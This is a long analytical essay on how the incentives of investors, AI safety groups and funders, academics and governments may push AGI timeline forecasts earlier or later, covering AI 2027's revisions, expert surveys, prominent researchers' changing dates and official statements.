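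In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found a similar fall in yields around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Average declines exceeded a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, lasted about six weeks, and were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier. Investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predict.

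In the standard model, falling rates mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations for falling rates that are consistent with faster growth. The gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would raise demand for safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data can't show which explanation is right.

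Chow and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If it creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to the rich. Markets may also be wrong. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, they said low rates could mean either that transformative AI was decades away or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. An investor who holds the second view can bet on rates rising, but may have to wait years for others to agree. The winnings would be worth little if AI had by then made everyone rich or killed them.

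## Safety organisations and their funders

Charities that warn about AI need donations, staff and press coverage, and an early date makes all of these easier to get. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $1 billion on AI safety before AGI arrives. If it expects AGI in five years rather than 25, it can give its grantees $200 million a year instead of $40 million.

An early date also strengthens the case for a pause. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027.

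People in the field also influence each other's timelines. Eli Lifland describes this in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In 2021 his median date for world-transforming AI was 2060, and he assumed that people in AI and AI safety leaned toward early dates. In mid-2024 he moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He may have learned good arguments from them or only absorbed their mood, and he no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind.

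Safety groups also have reasons to give later dates or stay silent, because they want officials and academics to take them seriously and a very early date can sound absurd. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking at a book talk why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres. The audience laughed. Wennerberg believes that safety researchers are sincere, but complains that some mention extinction too casually while others obscure it with "dry qualifiers".

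Campaigners may also fear that persuading the world that AGI is close will start a race among companies and governments to build it first. Some researchers keep the technical reasons for their timelines secret, in case those reasons help someone build AGI.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the online post "The AI Timelines Scam". It opens with an AI organisation that said AGI would probably come within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them would speed AGI up. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

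Taylor argued that predicting early dates attracts funding. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won €1.3 billion from the European Union, by her figure, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. She also argued that fear of a rival's AI helps researchers raise money, as some Americans had found when Japan launched an ambitious computing project in the 1980s.

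She also complained about how the field treats critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues "dared not be seen having lunch with me". When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised the leading approach to AI half a century later, researchers objected that he had no solution of his own. If only people with a plan for building AGI may criticise other plans, everyone left in the discussion has a reason to think AGI is achievable.

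Despite the title, Taylor did not think most of these people were consciously lying. She mainly blamed motivated belief.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the comments that she had counted the biases on only one side. He compared her post to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and advertising win it votes, without asking whether the same is true of Republicans. If biases toward early dates would exist whether or not the dates were wrong, finding them is little evidence that the dates are wrong. He suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating.

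Taylor answered that she could not honestly have written an equally convincing essay about biases toward later dates. She added that nobody could expect her to prove that no such biases existed.

Alexander made the stronger case overall. Taylor showed that the pressures exist, but not that they outweigh pressures in the opposite direction, and AI has since advanced quickly enough to make "within 20 years" look like a reasonable forecast to make in 2019. Her point about secrecy is stronger, because a listener who can't inspect the reasons for a date can judge it only by the speaker's reputation.

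### Open Philanthropy and the 2050 median

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has since accused Open Philanthropy of leaning toward later dates. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, then projected when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning software that could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She later moved the median to about 2040, as the wiki page *Open Philanthropy* records.

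Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, alleged that Open Philanthropy and its allies, especially in Oxford, had expected AI too late and underestimated its chance of causing catastrophe. He believed that they had reached these views by invalid reasoning and that the views were "in control of funding". In the discussion that followed, he blamed ordinary bureaucratic habits, saying that grantees tell a funder what it wants to hear and that a foundation likes to look daring without holding opinions that are too extreme.

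His most concrete example was a 2023 contest in which the foundation offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. According to Yudkowsky, all the money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won one of the top prizes, $50,000, for their argument about interest rates. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* worried that the foundation seemed to be losing its sense of urgency just as "we've hit crunch time".

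According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the foundation had discouraged people from treating the winners as a guide to its priorities. The judges did not agree with everything in the winning essays, and a different panel might have picked others. A contest meant to challenge people who already worry about AI might also favour less worried essays. But an argument that AGI would come well before 2050 should have challenged the judges too, so the results give Yudkowsky's charge some support.

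Open Philanthropy's defenders answered Yudkowsky in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One thought that most of the foundation's AI safety spending had been aimed at futures in which AI arrived in less than 30 years and posed a risk above 10%. Many staff believed they could do more good in those futures. A funder whose median forecast is late can still plan for earlier AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, publicly put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, although his median was about 2060. Yudkowsky replied that money offered "just in case" tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good.

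A report by Tom Davidson, one of Cotra's colleagues, suggested that AI could soon advance extremely fast. It came out two months after the release of ChatGPT, when such views had become more respectable, so a cynic might also question its timing. An engineer who worked on the report said that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the text was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared.

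The foundation's best defence is that people outside it expected even slower progress. Cotra predicted in her 2020 report that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation might have let forecasters know it wanted later dates. He offered no direct evidence, and a simpler explanation is that nearly everyone underestimated AI.

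Events since then support that explanation. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. A median of 2050 now looks too late, although the 20–30% growth in Cotra's definition has not happened. But if people with no connection to the foundation made the same mistake, or a bigger one, we don't need pressure inside the foundation to explain it.

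Yudkowsky may not prove closer than Cotra about the date. He says he told her only that nobody knew it and that hers was too late. But in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One commenter took the bet and the remark to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, and argued that Cotra would be closer if AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037.

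### Early dates that stayed private

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy considered senior advisers on AI. The speakers took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this quiet, because they worried that outsiders would learn that AI was important without learning that it was dangerous. This is one anonymous person's memory of an event seven years earlier. If it is accurate, some people close to the foundation hid how seriously they took early dates for strategic reasons, which is different from holding late dates for social reasons.

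Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in an online discussion after Cotra's report that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their reasons, because they feared spreading dangerous ideas. He also thought that early dates carried more stigma than late ones, and he suspected that people copied each other in a way that made their dates later on average. As weak evidence, he cited a poll attached to one of his posts, in which the dates people reached by their own reasoning were notably earlier than those they gave after taking everything into account.

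His opponent saw the opposite danger. Hardly anyone had publicly defended a median timeline under 20 years, so newcomers who heard that all reasonable people had such a timeline might copy each other.

Both effects are plausible, because people who defer to a group move toward whatever they think the group believes. Kokotajlo's respondents moved to later dates, while Lifland moved to earlier ones in 2024 after spending time with people who expected AGI soon. Early dates seem to carry less stigma now. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

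### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

*AI 2027*'s authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

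The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly, including in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains the August revision.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Original forecast |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo largely agreed with another researcher's case for a later date; Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and saw evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
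| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Progress was slower than in the scenario; a new model gave later dates |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Results from the finished model, plus Lifland's own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | AI was improving faster than expected at long coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New evidence and two new forecasting methods |
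| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all authors) | METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate |

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later throughout 2025, although an early date would have helped them more, so they were not simply giving the earliest date they could defend. Their return to 2027 in November 2026 also makes it unlikely that they had moved the dates to protect their credibility as 2027 approached.

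The later forecasts are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. In August the group decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. Until then, only some authors had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so the change may account for some of the shift toward earlier dates.

The group's dates also depend heavily on evidence from AI companies. One of its simpler methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He expected this gain to double every five months until programmers worked 20 times as fast, at which point a company could do without human programmers. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

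Anthropic's employees had estimated that AI made them four times as fast, and after a correction their surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With those figures, the same formula gives a date of about May 2027, a year earlier. Kokotajlo discounted the surveys because he thought employees probably overestimated the benefit, but they still influenced his forecast. METR's report, which prompted the November revision, was also about progress inside Anthropic. Similar dates from Anthropic and the AI Futures Project should therefore count as less than two independent opinions.

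In August, Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods of forecasting when an AI could replace a company's programmers, and he took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs to all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they picked their numbers. They tried to pick them before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple method's output before settling his numbers.

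Other people who follow AI closely have not moved as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

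### The year in the title

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that readers focused on dates more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. Alexander had tried to add some doubt at the launch by subtitling the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The year also made the authors easy to attack. After they published a new model at the end of 2025, *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". *The Guardian* wrote that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called the change "backpedaling".

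AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing an old "most likely" year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years. Some articles also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo because the group's website displayed Lifland's figures first, though it labelled them correctly. The group then put Kokotajlo's figures first.

Yudkowsky wrote that the title sacrificed "credibility come 2027" for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", and he now thinks only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Another commenter defended the published title, arguing that no alternative would have attracted as much attention.

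Even an excellent forecaster would often look wrong with a title that names a year, as AI 2027 does. Early in 2026, Lifland thought Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If that figure was exactly right, there was still an 80% chance that the year would end without AGI.

One member of the movement had already warned about this problem in 2023, after many leading scientists and executives had endorsed warnings of extinction. The writer imagined that if no catastrophe had occurred by 2028, politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, perhaps just as AI was becoming truly dangerous. The writer urged campaigners to say that nobody knew the date and that it might be more than a decade away.

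Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by then that few people would dismiss the warnings, and the writer agreed this was plausible. But another reader expected people who found AI useful and apparently harmless to accuse campaigners of having raised a false alarm.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has argued that most revisions to timelines should not affect what campaigners do. She thinks precise dates cause panic and invite people to quibble over the forecast, and that a pause would be a good idea whether AGI is three years away or fifteen. One reader disagreed, saying that forecasts had helped persuade people in government and sometimes gave later dates than those discussed at San Francisco parties.

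### Do dates follow the money?

Safety groups get their money in different ways, so they face different pressures. Open Philanthropy relies mainly on one couple's fortune and has little need to impress the public, but its grantees have reason to consider its views. The AI Futures Project relies entirely on donations and grants, according to the wiki page *AI Futures Project*. Groups that depend on many small donors have more to gain from publicity. Taylor expected early dates to attract money, while Yudkowsky accused the field's biggest funder of rewarding late ones, so whether a group gains from early or late dates may depend on who funds it.

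There is no good statistical evidence that safety groups change their dates to suit their donors. Kokotajlo's record, at least, doesn't fit the idea. His median forecast was already 2030 in November 2020, well before he ran a group that needed donations. It fell to 2027 in 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and went back to 2030 while he was running the donor-funded AI Futures Project. He had also risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company.

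Funders also support people whose dates differ from their own. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Yudkowsky accused of promoting late dates, helped pay for the podcast episode in which Lifland discussed *AI 2027*.

Comparing each group's forecast dates before and after its largest grants would be a better test than one person's history. Even then, a funder might choose groups that already share its views, so the groups' dates would match the funder's even if no one had changed a forecast to get a grant.

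## Academics and professional sceptics

University researchers need grants, students and the respect of colleagues, and these incentives can lead them to give earlier or later dates. Journalists often treat them as neutral judges of a timeline because they usually have no AI shares to sell and no campaign to run. Much of their caution dates from a time when the field promised too much.

### The promises of the 1960s

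In 1957 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved "within a generation".

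The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 for a computing project that included Minsky's group, and continued to pay about $3 million a year into the 1970s. Researchers' promises may not have won this money, because ARPA then preferred to pick talented people and let them choose their own projects. But the promises became hard to take back. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers had promised the agency too much, delivered less, and felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more".

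In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. Some scientists, whose funding his report could decide, wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill's 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the size of the problem. A program that considers ten options at each step has 1,000 sequences to check after three steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy puzzle may be useless on a real problem.

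The council then ended most of its support for AI research, which survived at only a few British universities. American military funding shrank at about the same time, partly because Congress had begun requiring defence research to have a military purpose. Researchers call such collapses AI winters. Another came in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in programs built from hand-written rules.

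The funding cuts came six to sixteen years after the promises and mostly missed the people who had made them. Minsky won computing's highest award in 1969, Simon and Newell won it in 1975, and Simon won a Nobel Prize in 1978. Younger British researchers who had promised nothing lost their grants. A bold date could therefore help the person who gave it and hurt everyone else in the field, so academics have good reason to disapprove of colleagues who make bold claims.

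### Pulls toward later dates

In a 2019 online debate about timelines, one participant argued that late dates were the dominant view among AI researchers. The participant said that researchers who had lived through an AI winter feared losing credibility and funding again, and saw a late date as more scientifically respectable. A young lecturer may have to defend a forecast of "2028" to a hiring committee, but probably not a forecast of "decades".

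Researchers may also doubt a rival method because its success would make their own work obsolete. During the 2010s, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, replaced many of the hand-designed techniques that specialists in vision and language had spent careers refining. Companies have since improved AI largely by scaling, or training similar networks with more data and computing power. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the decisive work will take place in companies that can spend billions of dollars, and university research will matter far less than it would if AGI required new ideas. Professors therefore have a professional interest in doubting that scaling is enough, whether or not they are aware of it.

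Some people have built careers on scepticism about AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, writes books and a newsletter criticising the leading approach to AI, and he testified beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Reporters go to him when they need a dissenting view. He has also had a commercial stake in alternative approaches through two companies he co-founded, one of which he sold to Uber in 2016.

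A sceptic with subscribers has more to lose by changing their mind than an anonymous one. Six years after arguing the sceptical side of a 2019 debate, one participant returned to it and wrote "wow, I was way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. A columnist known for scepticism would find it much harder to publish such an admission.

### Pulls toward earlier dates

Grant committees still prefer research that might matter soon. Universities also sell advice, and another participant in the 2019 debate thought this gave academics even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous. Telling a government that AI brings great opportunities and risks advertises the services of people who offer to explain both. A government will value this advice more if it thinks it has five years to prepare rather than fifty.

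Many academics also hope to work for AI companies. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. A student who wants such a job has a reason not to dismiss what the companies are trying to build. But the companies also hire talented sceptics. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of current methods, spent twelve years at Meta.

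### What researchers say in surveys

There is little sign that researchers keep early dates to themselves for fear of looking foolish. If they did, surveys that publish only combined answers should give earlier dates than public statements do. AI Impacts' older comparison instead found somewhat earlier dates in public statements.

For a decade, surveys also gave fairly late dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050. The median was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers, a smaller gap than one might expect between enthusiasts and the establishment.

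The AI Impacts surveys, which use a more demanding definition, gave a 50% date of 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The thirteen-year shift followed the release of ChatGPT. Academics' grants and careers had hardly changed in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so new evidence explains the shift better than new incentives do. But Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Dates for tasks expected soon have less room to move, but the difference suggests that a general change of mood contributed to the shift.

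One question in the 2023 survey offers an indirect check on self-censorship. Instead of giving an AGI date, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in ten years would need another thirty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about machines doing every task. If they had been hiding much earlier dates, the gap should have been larger.

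Survey respondents may not be typical of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew replies from 15% of the 18,459 researchers it reached, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract optimists about the field. AI Impacts pays respondents to raise the response rate, which should bring in some people who don't care about the subject. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that comparison can't detect differences in enthusiasm within a group.

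The survey's largest known split has no obvious link to money. In all three editions, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2016, the first group expected it in 30 years and the second in 74. Seniority and citation counts, which might affect how freely people speak, did not predict researchers' dates that year.

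AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The title also describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that academics' dates have been moving in the same direction as everyone else's. According to Alexander, 72% of the respondents, who were mostly academics, wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

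The survey is poor evidence of what academics expect now. Since they answered, companies have trained models to reason at length before replying and have used them to write software. The answers also predate the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues, in November 2026, to move their dates earlier. A newspaper that reports the 2024 results as academics' current view will probably give a later date than the same people would choose today.

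### The panel that doubted scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. There were 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities and a fifth from corporate research. They were volunteers, not a random sample, and the society has long included researchers who work on methods other than deep learning.

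Academics also have a professional interest in whether scaling will fail, because if it does, the field will still need the kind of research universities do. Those who predict failure may still be right, and may know more about what the leading method lacks because they have studied the alternatives.

The 76% figure is compatible with the dates in the AI Impacts surveys because it doesn't measure when researchers expect AGI. A researcher could think that AGI needs two new ideas and expect somebody to find both by 2030.

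The question has since become harder to settle, because companies now combine large networks with extra training in reasoning, tools for running code and multiple models that check each other. Believers in scaling can call this the current approach with more computing, while sceptics can call it the new ideas that scaling needed. The panel's question did not define "current approaches" precisely enough to rule out either reading, so both sides can claim that the past two years proved them right.

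Researchers' views on policy may have changed more clearly. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to fully control the systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't measure the change precisely. Academics may also find it easier to support a slowdown that would mainly affect companies.

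### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all award-winning pioneers of deep learning, have similar expertise. Each has changed jobs or started an organisation since 2023, so we can check whether their AI timelines changed at the same time.

| | Earlier view | Later view | Change of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AGI 30 to 50 years away or more | March 2023: 20 years or less; May 2023 and August 2025: 5 to 20 years | Left Google in May 2023 |
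| Bengio | Human-level AI decades or even centuries away | 2023: most likely 5 to 20 years; October 2025: major risks in 5 to 10 years, perhaps sooner | Launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025, while staying at the University of Montreal |
| LeCun | 2023: human-level AI years away, if not decades | October 2024: several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer | Left Meta in late 2025 to start a company |

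Hinton moved his date earlier while he still worked at Google, and left about two months later to speak freely about the dangers, so his employment there doesn't explain the change. He had been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and came to think that digital systems had a decisive advantage because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share what they learn. Readers can evaluate that argument without knowing who employed him.

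Bengio also changed his dates about two years before he had an organisation to fund. That organisation, LawZero, aims to build safer kinds of AI and started with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, so he now has some of the same incentives as other safety groups. He has said that he paid too little attention to the risks for years because he wanted to feel good about his work. If so, his bias before 2023 was toward complacency.

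LeCun's incentives have changed the most. His employer, Meta, was giving away its AI models, and fear of powerful AI could have led to rules against that, so his reassuring statements suited the company. But in 2025 Meta set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and he kept saying publicly that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, would not lead to human-level AI. That was awkward for Meta, which is good evidence that he meant it.

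LeCun's company is developing "world models", which learn from video and other data to predict the consequences of actions. Alexander values it at $3 billion. LeCun described the approach in a 2022 paper, so he held this view before he had a stake in it, but he now has a large financial incentive not to decide that language models are enough. His investors need to hear that the popular method will fail and that his will work before their money runs out. In March 2025 he said his approach might work on a small scale within three to five years, with human-level AI perhaps a decade or so away.

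LeCun pointed to the same kind of incentive in Nvidia's Jensen Huang. When Huang predicted in 2023 that AI would rival people within five years, LeCun said there was an AI war and "he's supplying the weapons".

The dates are closer than the public argument suggests. LeCun's "several years, if not a decade" falls within Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years. In October 2024, LeCun said that he and Altman did not disagree, since Altman had predicted superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which LeCun took to mean roughly six to nine years. He added that AI almost always takes longer than people expect. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio mainly about which method will work and whether the result will be dangerous, so journalists who contrast him with them as the one with the late date misdescribe the dispute.

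### The sceptics' arguments

Marcus was making his main argument in the 1990s, before he had a newsletter. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the final 1 to a 0. A child would have grasped the rule "copy what you see", but the network had learned only the patterns in its examples. Marcus believes that today's much larger models have the same weakness, and that they have been trained on so many examples that they rarely meet an unfamiliar case but can still fail badly when they do. He thinks reliable AI will need explicit rules and symbols as well as learned patterns.

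Modern models are far more flexible than that small network. They can also write and run computer programs, so they have a way to apply exact rules. Marcus counts this as support for the combination he recommends. He may be right, but it also weakens his argument as a reason to expect a late date, because companies have already begun to build that combination.

Marcus has also made some of his doubts testable. He and Bengio, with many others, co-wrote the ten-abilities test of AGI, on which GPT-5 scored close to zero for storing new long-term memories. Marcus profits from doubt, but that doesn't affect the score, which a better model could raise.

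In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, can change the world without being a separate species or a superintelligence. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They also have a sceptical book and newsletter to sell.

They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, and that the last is slow however clever the method is. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that many American hospitals adopted. It did well in its developer's tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was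 partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Hospitals have good reason to spend years checking for such mistakes before trusting a machine, and a more capable model would still need checking.

This is a strong reason to distrust early dates for automating medicine or for a huge jump in economic growth. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Jack Clark's forecast that an AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028, because an AI company can use a model in its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers to change.

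## Governments and official bodies

Officials have budgets to win and voters to calm, and their incentives depend on their jobs. Readers often trust an official date more than a company's because a government isn't selling AI, but these incentives can also affect the dates officials give.

A politician can use an early date to justify spending on data centres, subsidies for domestic chip makers or controls on exports to a rival. An early date also creates pressure to act. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". A president who told those voters that superintelligence was two years away would have to explain what the government was doing about it. A president who called it distant, or didn't mention it, could more easily leave domestic companies alone.

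Security agencies suffer more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm, and a threat that seems close brings them funding, so they have reason to favor early dates.

Budget forecasters have reason to favor late dates. Suppose a government collects $5 trillion a year in tax. If AI added one percentage point to growth every year, the economy after ten years would be about 10% larger than without it. At the same tax rates, revenue would also be about 10% higher, or roughly $500 billion a year at today's level. Politicians would spend that money in advance, so cautious forecasters don't assume faster growth will last until it shows up in the data. A budget forecast of ordinary growth through 2036 is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote it expect AGI after 2036.

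### Fear of a rival's AI

In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could draw logical conclusions from stored facts. Americans had reason to worry, because Japanese firms were overtaking theirs in memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded companies selling AI, co-wrote a 1983 book warning that Japan could take the lead in computing. American firms set up a joint research company, and the Pentagon began a programme whose goals included self-driving tanks. The Pentagon spent about $1 billion on its programme over the next decade, while Japan's whole project cost roughly $400 million.

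By 1992 the Japanese project had built working prototypes but nothing like a thinking machine. That year the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get more money from Washington. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that outsiders had exaggerated its aims, but the head of a disappointing project has an obvious reason to say so. The American scientists are better witnesses, because their account embarrassed their own field.

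Claims about a rival are especially hard to check. Japan's researchers needed an ambitious goal to justify their budget, and American researchers could cite that goal as a threat without asking whether Japan was likely to reach it.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar argument when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme.

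China's best-known public plans give no date for AGI. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, which China could achieve without AGI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Anyone who says Beijing has promised AGI by 2030 is probably misreading one of these targets. China may have more ambitious secret plans, and it has a reason to use modest language in public, since bold talk of AGI would strengthen the American case for export controls.

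### Von der Leyen's "next year"

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited an AI timeline in a speech about the EU's budget. She recalled that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible budget because nobody could know where technology would be by the end of a seven-year spending plan, and a surprisingly early date suited that argument.

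Scientists asked where the date had come from. After what they called a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the scientists' open letter, which calls these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and asks her to retract the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) dates the letter to 10 November. Shrishak and Birhane report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that it had more than 200 signatures a week later.

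The executives' forecasts were less definite than von der Leyen's. In March 2024 Huang gave a five-year forecast, which implied 2029, and Amodei had written "possibly by 2026 or 2027". She kept the earliest year, 2026, and dropped the "possibly". Anyone who had already heard Amodei's forecast had no reason to change their own date when she repeated it.

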